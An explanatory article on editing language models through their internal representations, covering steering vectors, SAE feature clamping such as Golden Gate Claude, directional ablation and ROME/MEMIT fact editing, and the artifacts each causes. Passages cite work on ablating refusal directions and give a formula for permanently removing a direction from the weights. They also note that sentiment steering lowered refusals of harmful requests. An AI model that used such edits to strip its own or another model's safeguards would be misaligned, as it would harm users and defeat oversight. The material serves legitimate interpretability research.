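# Editing language models through their internal representations, and the behavioural artifacts that result

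## How a model's internal representations are edited

Representation editing, also known as representation engineering or activation engineering, changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. To make answers more formal, for example, someone can find the pattern of numbers inside the model that goes with formality and strengthen it directly, instead of asking for formality in the prompt or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on formal text. Representation editing often needs only a few hundred example texts and no training, but it also tends to have unwanted side effects, from a stray topic appearing in the reply to the reply collapsing into one repeated word.

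### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, the model Braun studied). The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and the model uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

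The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is its representation. "Hidden state" and "activation" mean the same thing. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write a layer as two additions:

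h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both parts of each layer add to the hidden state without replacing anything, so it behaves like a running total, called the residual stream. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 14 is still in the total at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. This makes editing convenient, but Izawa and colleagues suspect that it also causes side effects, because information about facts, places and truthfulness shares the same stream and an edit there can disturb all of it.

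### Concepts as directions

This kind of editing relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea to word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". If v is a direction of length 1, the amount of the concept in a hidden state h is the projection v·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

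Braun separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis (some concepts are roughly directions) from a strong one (nearly all are), and judges the strong one almost certainly false for today's language models. The counterexamples include small networks in which different distances along one direction represent entirely different things. Steering requires only the weak version, as long as the concept being steered is one of those that are roughly directions.

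The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Take pairs of texts that match in everything except the trait, run the model on both, and record the hidden states at one layer. Suppose that in pair i the text with the trait gives c_i + t + e_i and the text without it gives c_i + e′_i, where c_i is what the pair has in common, t is the trait's contribution and the e terms are noise. Subtraction removes c_i. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise, and what remains is close to t:

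v = (mean hidden state with the trait) − (mean hidden state without it)

A steering vector is the difference between the mean hidden state on texts with a trait and the mean on texts without it. If the texts with the trait are also all longer, the vector partly represents length as well. Braun used 250 multiple-choice questions per vector and recorded the hidden state at the answer letter, once with the letter that showed the behaviour and once with the other. Izawa and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of replies written under system prompts that either called for a trait or discouraged it.

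A difference of means only finds directions for concepts the researcher already had in mind. The other common source of directions, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), doesn't require choosing concepts in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. A training penalty keeps most of the weights at zero for any one token. Researchers then try to name each direction, called an SAE feature, by looking at the texts on which it is active. Anthropic made its Golden Gate Claude demonstration by increasing the activation of a single feature for the bridge. Izawa and colleagues note that SAEs take a lot of computation, that their features often track single words or local context, and that training from a different random starting point can produce different features.

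### Addition, clamping and ablation

The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several functions for applying a direction to a hidden state and names plain addition as the most popular. Clamping and directional ablation matter as much here. Clamping sets the amount of the direction to a fixed value c, whatever it was before, and directional ablation removes the direction. The example in the table uses a hidden state of two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the direction v = (1, 0), so v·h = 3. The last column repeats the calculation for a second token.

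| Operation | Formula | h = (3, 4) | h = (−2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10v | h + 10v | (13, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Clamp to 6 | h + (6 − v·h)v | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Ablate | h − (v·h)v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Addition moves both tokens by the same amount and keeps the gap of 5 between them. Clamping removes the gap, and so does ablation, which is clamping to zero. The second number stays at 4 throughout this example, but an edit usually affects other concepts too. Suppose another concept lies along u = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 10v then unintentionally raises the amount of u by 6. Braun cites a real case of such overlap, in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

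The steering strength is the number that multiplies the vector, and it means little without a unit. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) reports that hidden states have a length of about 100 at the steered layer of Llama-3.2-1B and about 2,200 at that of Qwen3-1.7B. Once multiplied, a vector of length 10 is a tenth as long as the hidden state in Llama but less than half a percent as long in Qwen. Pletenev therefore measures strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) uses the distance between the two groups' averages as the unit, so a strength of 1 is the full distance from the bad group's average to the good group's.

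Clamping also comes in one-sided forms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines a cap, which lowers the projection to a threshold only where it exceeds it, and a floor, which raises it only where it falls short. In the table's example a cap at 6 would leave both tokens alone. (The names are not settled: the formula that Lambert gives for "activation capping" is a floor in this sense.)

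Neither adding a fixed vector nor clamping activations to a target is the safer edit in general. An edit that leaves most tokens alone seems likely to do less harm, and Herbster and colleagues found some support for this. On Llama-3.3-70B, adding a fixed vector lowered scores on three general tests at the strengths they had picked as best. Moving only the tokens below a threshold up to a target did less damage, with one exception. Under honesty steering, ordinary text unrelated to honesty also fell near or below the threshold, so the edit changed that text too. For SAE features, however, *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found clamping worse than addition on average.

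Ablation carries its own risk because zero may not be a normal value for the component being removed. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the ablated hidden state isn't guaranteed to be at a meaningful position, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. A hidden state unlike those the later layers received in training is called off-distribution.

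### From a temporary edit to a permanent one

Adding a vector while a model runs may seem different in kind from rewriting its weights, the stored numbers that training produced. For addition there is no real difference. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out, many of the vectors inside a model are outputs of a linear layer Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector, the bias. Steer that output and the brackets can move:

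(Wh + b) + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

Replacing a layer's bias b with b + mv, where v is the steering vector and m its multiplier, stores the steering in the model file, so anyone who loads the file runs the steered model with no extra code. If the layer has no bias, one can be added. The edit matches steering at runtime exactly only when the steering applies to every token. Braun's method steers only the tokens after the user's prompt, which this edit can't reproduce because a bias applies to every token.

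Ablation can be made permanent in a similar way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives a rule for replacing W with W − vvᵀW in every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no layer can write anything along v. Caps and floors can't be made permanent this way because they compare each token's activation with a threshold, which a fixed W or b can't do.

Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuning in the same way, as a shift in a layer's output. Changing the weights by ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·h, which depends on the layer's input h, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift at every token. A steering vector also has far fewer parameters. For a square layer 4,096 numbers wide, it has 4,096. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains two small matrices and adds their product to the weights, has 16,384 at rank 2, and full fine-tuning changes about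 16.8 million.

In some methods, the researcher chooses the hidden state h* that certain inputs should produce, then trains the weights to reduce the squared distance between h* and the state the model computes. The loss usually includes a second term that penalises changes on unrelated text. Unlike a constant steering vector, such an edit can act on text about one subject and leave other text unaffected. It is also less transparent. The researcher knows exactly what a steering vector adds to each hidden state, whereas training specifies only the target, and the weights it changes also process all other text.

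### What goes wrong, and how to measure it

An artifact is an unintended feature of the model's behaviour that an edit causes. The crudest artifact is broken text, and its most common form is repetition. After one factual edit in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), the model produced "Dutch Dutch language Dutch language" and kept repeating itself. In other cases, the steered topic appears in answers to unrelated questions, or the model breaks off mid-answer and starts again. Off-target effects in fluent text, where the edit changes some other behaviour, are the hardest to notice, as with the refusals above.

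Edits can also leave a trace that a classifier can detect. Pletenev hoped to use this trace as a watermark. The method steers a model towards a trait such as formality, feeds the finished text back through the unsteered model, and looks for the trace in the hidden states. For comparison, Pletenev also steered the models in a random direction at the same strength. After a program had paraphrased the text, the classifier scored 0.70 on Llama and 0.90 on Qwen for formality, and 0.86 and 0.97 for the random direction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the classifier mostly detected that the model had been steered, regardless of the direction's meaning. At the lowest strength, scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.65. Both models have under 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

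To say how much damage an edit does, researchers need a measure of coherence, meaning whether text is fluent, consistent and relevant to the request. The traditional one is perplexity, which *In-Context Editing* (2024) defines for a text of T tokens as

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A repetitive loop can score well on perplexity, where lower is supposed to be better, because it is extremely predictable. If a measuring model gives every token a probability of 1/20, perplexity is 20. If it gives each repeated word in a loop a probability of 0.95, perplexity is about 1.05, close to the best possible score of 1. Pletenev found a setting on Qwen that kept perplexity at 1.15 times normal even though one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop. *In-Context Editing* notes the opposite error, in which a successful edit raises perplexity because the edited fact is itself surprising.

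Counting repetition detects looping text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, follows fluency more closely than perplexity does. Pletenev discarded any setting where more than 5% of completions were empty or had fewer than half of their four-word sequences unique. Neither count measures meaning. Every four-item sequence is unique in Xu and colleagues' example of incoherent text, "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##".

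Many studies also run MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to check that the edited model has kept its general ability, but a steady score is weak evidence that an edit is safe. Izawa and colleagues found that for five of six steered personas the score fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's prose had already broken down. The test misses most of this damage because choosing a letter takes one token, while the damage mostly appears over many tokens. MMLU can still detect some harm, as it was one of the three tests on which Herbster and colleagues found that fixed addition hurt performance.

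The remaining option is to use a second language model as a judge. Chen and colleagues wrote a widely used prompt for this in 2025, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints. Its scale runs from 0 for text that "makes absolutely no sense" to 100 for a clear answer with no sign of confusion. The judge is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct, so a fluent falsehood can score 100. However, the prompt also reserves 100 for answers free of hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with that instruction. Herbster and colleagues had their judge score only fluency, structure and grammar, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the Chen prompt.

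Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings on about 1,200 texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for whether the text followed the instruction. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.82 on a smaller set. In 176 cases, the judge gave full marks for following the instruction where the human rater saw only a weak connection.

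A judge can also miss damage that builds up across a conversation. Over five turns of honesty steering, every method Herbster and colleagues tried kept coherence close to that of the unsteered honest model. But the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn was highest under fixed addition, although this share rises in long conversations even without steering.

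## Golden Gate Claude and the strength at which feature steering damages a model

In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. Its researchers had clamped one SAE feature far above its normal range. The demonstration ran for 24 hours and did not establish how far someone can raise a feature before the model stops being useful. Anthropic measured this on 29 other features later that year, and in 2025 a researcher at Hugging Face tried to rebuild the demonstration on a small open model.

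### Finding and clamping the bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on hidden states from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the SAE's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states.

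One feature reached its highest values almost only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek text and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

To clamp a feature, the researchers replaced its activation f in the SAE's reconstruction with a chosen value c. They left everything else alone, including the part of the hidden state h that the SAE fails to rebuild. If d is the feature's direction, the edit comes to

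h_new = h + (c − f)d

On a token where the feature is inactive, f is zero, so clamping adds c times the direction. The bridge feature is inactive on most text, so clamping it adds the same vector almost everywhere. The researchers clamped the feature at every token, including those in the user's question.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured c in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. According to an appendix, the researchers typically tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature reached by itself, and the researchers suspected this was because related features are normally active together, whereas they were raising only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

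### What the model wrote

When the researchers asked the unedited model about its physical form, it replied that it was software and had none. When they set the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum and asked again, its answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge, a famous suspension bridge", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Anthropic said that the public version, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The announcement didn't give the strength used for that version.

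The software developer Simon Willison (2024) asked Golden Gate Claude for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply had a title, a list of ingredients with quantities and seven numbered steps. But the ingredients included "1 box Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater, and one step called for a hot air balloon or a helicopter. The sentences were grammatical apart from the non-word "divtain".

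In *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), another user challenges the model to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model accepts the rules, breaks them within a few turns, concedes and asks to try again. Nearly every sentence is fluent, but the damage goes beyond an intruding topic, because the model also makes false statements about the conversation. Its first message welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge, yet it later writes that this message didn't mention the bridge at all.

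The grammar probably held because the edit changed one component among many. The features that carried the request, the recipe format and the syntax kept their values at the edited layer, and the later layers could still use them. A constant push towards bridge words also has very different effects at different points in a sentence. Language models convert scores into probabilities in such a way that adding a fixed amount to a word's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 150. Where the sentence leaves the choice of noun open and "bridge" had a 1% chance, it now has about 60%. Where the grammar calls for some other word and "bridge" had one chance in 100,000, it still has only about 0.15%. With a factor of a million, "bridge" would reach 91% even there, and the sentence would fall apart. (A real edit passes through many layers and doesn't raise a single word by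 a constant amount, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Replies like these, picked for being striking, don't measure how much an edit damages a model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, used standard tests instead. The team chose 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, from the same 34-million-feature SAE. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each one at nine strengths from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. At every strength, the model answered questions from MMLU and from PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research. The team sampled ten answers per question, which leaves some noise in the scores.

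Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range, which was roughly the same for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The team called this range the "sweet spot". The bridge feature wasn't one of the 29, but if it behaved like them, a clamp at 10 times its maximum was well outside the range, which would be consistent with the pretzel recipe.

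*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this decline, in which the model strayed from the request before its grammar broke down. The team asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and" while raising the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At strength 0 the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5 it wrote "she answered politely" and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12 it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence, and ended with "in't we?"

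Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) object in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a steady MMLU score doesn't show that a feature works. The score might hold because steering at those strengths hardly changes the model. This is a fair criticism of the capability tests alone, but Anthropic's bias tests covered the same range of strengths, and in those tests steering some features changed the answers a great deal.

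One of those tests was BBQ, which measures how much a model's answers rely on stereotypes in nine categories, such as age and religion. The others were multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. The table shows some of the changes that occurred when the team raised a feature within the range −5 to 5.

| Feature | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | up 10% |
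| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
| Immigration-specific feature | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | down 47% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | down 25% |

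(For the political questions these seem to be percentage points, since the 25% fall is a drop from 25% of answers to nearly none.)

The pro-life feature moved the immigration answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. According to the appendix, the immigration feature responds to the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which is only one part of the subject. The gender feature raised the age-bias score by more than the gender-bias score. These effects occurred at strengths that did not noticeably lower MMLU scores, so a strength that is safe for general ability may still change answers on subjects other than the feature's own.

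Some of the spillover may come from associations the model already had rather than from steering itself. When the team instead prompted the model to hold a particular view on abortion, its answers on immigration changed too. The share of anti-immigration answers was 16.3% after a prompt that generally supported abortion rights and 51.45% after one that generally opposed abortion. The study reports no comparison vector, such as a random direction at the same strength, so its results can't separate the effect of a feature's meaning from the effect of disturbing the model in general.

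The most encouraging results came from two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Both tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

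### What a feature responds to and what it does

Anthropic concluded from the off-target effects that the contexts in which a feature is active are not enough to predict the effect of raising it. Features are named for the text on which they are active, but the effect of raising one depends on how later layers use its direction. Nothing in an SAE's training ensures that raising a feature found in discussions of gender bias will make the model less biased or leave its answers about age unchanged.

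A feature's name can still be a good first guess at what steering it will do. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variables to division by zero. When they increased its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they decreased it on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. But they studied this feature closely because it seemed promising, so it is weak evidence of how often names match effects.

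A feature's name can also misdescribe the contexts in which the feature is active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, warns that people name features after their strongest examples, and that most of the time when the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Ronge and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, where a feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the first part of the word "coffin". They reduced the feature's activation and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered one used words such as "casket". The feature consistently affected a string of letters rather than references to the drink.

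Later work tries to test the effects of steering directly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output, and offers a way to find those that steer effectively. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) proposes testing each feature at a range of strengths, checking coherence at each one, and comparing the results with those from a matched random direction. This can reveal features whose effect weakens or changes at higher strengths while the text remains coherent, which a test at a single strength would miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) considers whether raising the same feature has comparable effects in different contexts.

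### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Claude's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic could examine the bridge edit. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, attempted the same edit on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower as the topic. Louapre found one feature that was clearly about the tower at layer 15 of the model's 32 layers. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

Louapre took Anthropic's working range to be 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activation. In this Llama model, that would mean strengths of about 25 to 50, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre couldn't explain why Claude still worked at such high multiples. Multiples of a feature's maximum may be a misleading unit. Hidden states at layer 15 of the Llama model have a length of about 15, so steering at ten times the maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the hidden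 state. The ratio in Claude may have been much smaller.

Even at lower strengths, no single value suited every prompt. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

To find the best compromise, Louapre ran 50 prompts at a series of strengths up to about 14. A second language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Louapre combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

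score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a gibberish answer gets zero however often it mentions the tower. A plain average would have ranked the unsteered model highest, because that model rarely mentioned the tower but got nearly full marks on the other two scores.

Below a strength of 5, steering did almost nothing. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower but became less fluent and worse at following instructions, with an abrupt change at around 7 to 9. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best value was 8.5, which is a little over half the typical length of a hidden state at that layer and less than twice the feature's highest natural activation. Louapre interprets this to mean that the added vector shouldn't overwhelm what the hidden state already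 contains. The combined score was noisy even with 50 prompts, so 8.5 is only approximately the best value.

Louapre then tested that setting on 400 prompts. The average scores were 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is about 1.0, but the combined score, which takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, was only 0.44 because many answers failed completely on at least one of the three measures.

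Clamping the feature at 8.5, instead of adding 8.5 to it, produced more mentions of the tower without lowering the other scores. This agrees with Anthropic's choice to clamp but contradicts the average result in *AxBench*, which used different models and many concepts. If the text has just mentioned the tower and the feature is already at 4.77, adding 8.5 raises it to about 13.3, which is well into the range that gave gibberish, while clamping keeps it at 8.5. If avoiding this overshoot explained the result, clamping should mainly have improved fluency, but it increased mentions instead. Louapre suspects that clamping also counteracts other features that suppress the tower, but didn't test this.

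Changing how the software picks tokens also helped. Louapre lowered the temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, and penalized tokens that had already appeared. This made the output less repetitive and more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. The penalty blocks loops in the output but doesn't change the edited hidden states, so a steered model that looks fluent with the penalty may look worse without it.

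Steering several features at once worked little better than steering one. Louapre found 19 features that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, selected eight from four middle layers, and used an automated search to find a strength for each. Fluency and instruction-following improved slightly, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the combined score hardly changed. If Anthropic's researchers were right that a single feature needs extreme values because the features that usually activate with it are inactive, raising those features too should have helped more. The eight features may have duplicated one another, or the search may have missed the best combination, which is easy with such a noisy score.

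Louapre also gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. On the same 400 prompts, the prompted model had a combined score of 1.67, against 0.44 for basic steering, and its fluency was about twice as high. Clamping and the repetition penalty narrowed the gap, but the system prompt still worked better. *AxBench* had also ranked SAE steering far below prompting, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that its results understate how well the method works.

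## Writing a new fact into a model's weights

Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature affected nearly everything Claude wrote. Correcting one fact requires a much narrower edit, which changes the model's answers about one subject and leaves the rest alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which attempts this by changing a single weight matrix. One edit usually works and leaves the text fluent. Making many edits to the same model seriously damaged it, and later studies found that even a successful edit can be shallow.

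### Finding the layer

GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Suppose someone wants to change that answer to "Paris". To find out which part of the model retrieves the city, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times, first normally. In the second run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the building. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the normal run. If the model then outputs "Seattle" again, that hidden state carried the information needed for the answer.

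Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs at that token over ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when they process the end of its name. They chose layer 18 of 48 for their edits.

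### From a key to a value

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the key k represents the subject and the value Wk represents the information the model retrieves about it. ROME edits W in three steps.

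1. **Compute the key.** Run the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the vectors that enter W at the last token. Call the average k\*.
2. **Find the value.** Replace the MLP's output at that token with an adjustable vector, and use gradient descent to adjust it until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. Call the result v\*. No weights have changed yet.
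3. **Change the weights.** Find a new matrix Ŵ that maps k\* exactly to v\* and disturbs the values of existing keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys the matrix already handles. Nobody has a full list of those keys, so the team estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded on Wikipedia text, up to a constant factor that cancels out of the formula. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the researcher wants and the one the model now gives. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*.

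The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column times a row. Any other key k receives part of the edit, equal to the gap multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Suppose each key has only two numbers, ordinary text mostly uses the first, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* = (1, 1), a key of (1, 0) receives about 1% of the edit and a key of (0, 1) receives about 99%. Multiplying by C⁻¹ therefore puts the new fact mostly in directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

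### What one edit does to the text

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. In 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. On similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. The fluency score, which falls when text repeats two- and three-word sequences, dropped only from 626.6 to 621.9.

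The samples show some damage that these scores miss. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one reply described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, which the team calls "essence drift". In a more successful example, an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers also compared ROME's text with text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, over 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less likely to rate it as more fluent.

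### MEMIT and thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between that target and the current hidden state. After recomputing the hidden states, the method has layer 4 supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. At each layer the change in weights is

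Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the changes in output that those keys should receive, and C₀ is a multiple of the average kkᵀ on ordinary text. A larger C₀ protects old knowledge more and makes the edit weaker. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new key to map exactly to its value, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which allows it to solve for many facts at once.

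The table shows GPT-J's scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The first two columns are percentages of cases. Consistency measures how closely the model's text about a subject resembles Wikipedia text that fits the new fact.

| Method | New answer preferred | Similar subjects still right | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
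| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

The percentages come from comparing two answers, so ROME's 50.2 is about what chance would give. Its fluency score remained fairly high even though its consistency score was close to zero, probably because varied nonsense can pass a test for repetition. MEMIT did far better, but it had the advantage of making all its changes in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. MEMIT's score on similar subjects fell steadily over 2,000 edits, as ROME's had, although the model lost only about a third as many of the earlier edits as it did with ROME.

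### The edits that broke ROME

The same study found that a single ROME edit could suddenly disable a model. After such a "disabling edit", the model typically repeated one word, failed at ordinary tasks, lost the facts from earlier edits and could not be edited again.

In March 2024 Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these failures to the original code. They inserted 5,000 facts into GPT-J separately and found that some of the edits changed the weights far more than the rest. Nothing in ROME's formula explained this, but the code did not match the formula. The formula uses the averaged key k\* throughout. The code used k\* in some places and, in others, a key k° computed from the prompt alone, without the random openings:

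Δ = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

This version still maps k° exactly to v\*, so the edit appears to succeed. The division is probably the problem, because the mixed denominator can come close to zero when the two keys differ, while the correct one, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, is always positive. If the mixed denominator is a hundredth of the correct value, the weight change is roughly a hundred times too large and affects many other keys.

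The corrected version, r-ROME, uses k\* everywhere. Gupta and colleagues then made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J with each version. The overall score, a harmonic mean of the results on the edited prompt, rewordings and similar subjects, was 57.53 for the original code and 80.20 for r-ROME. The sudden collapse no longer occurred, but some gradual damage remained. On similar subjects, the model edited with r-ROME gave the right answer the higher probability only 59.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

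### Growing weights

Part of the gradual damage comes from weights that grow with each edit. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked this growth with a matrix norm, which measures the overall size of a matrix's entries as a single number. The norm of the edited matrix rose by 317% under ROME and 61% under MEMIT over a long series of edits to GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning changed the norms by at most 0.27%. Their remedy keeps only the most important entries of each new value vector. It preserved over 70% of the model's general abilities, so substantial damage could remain.

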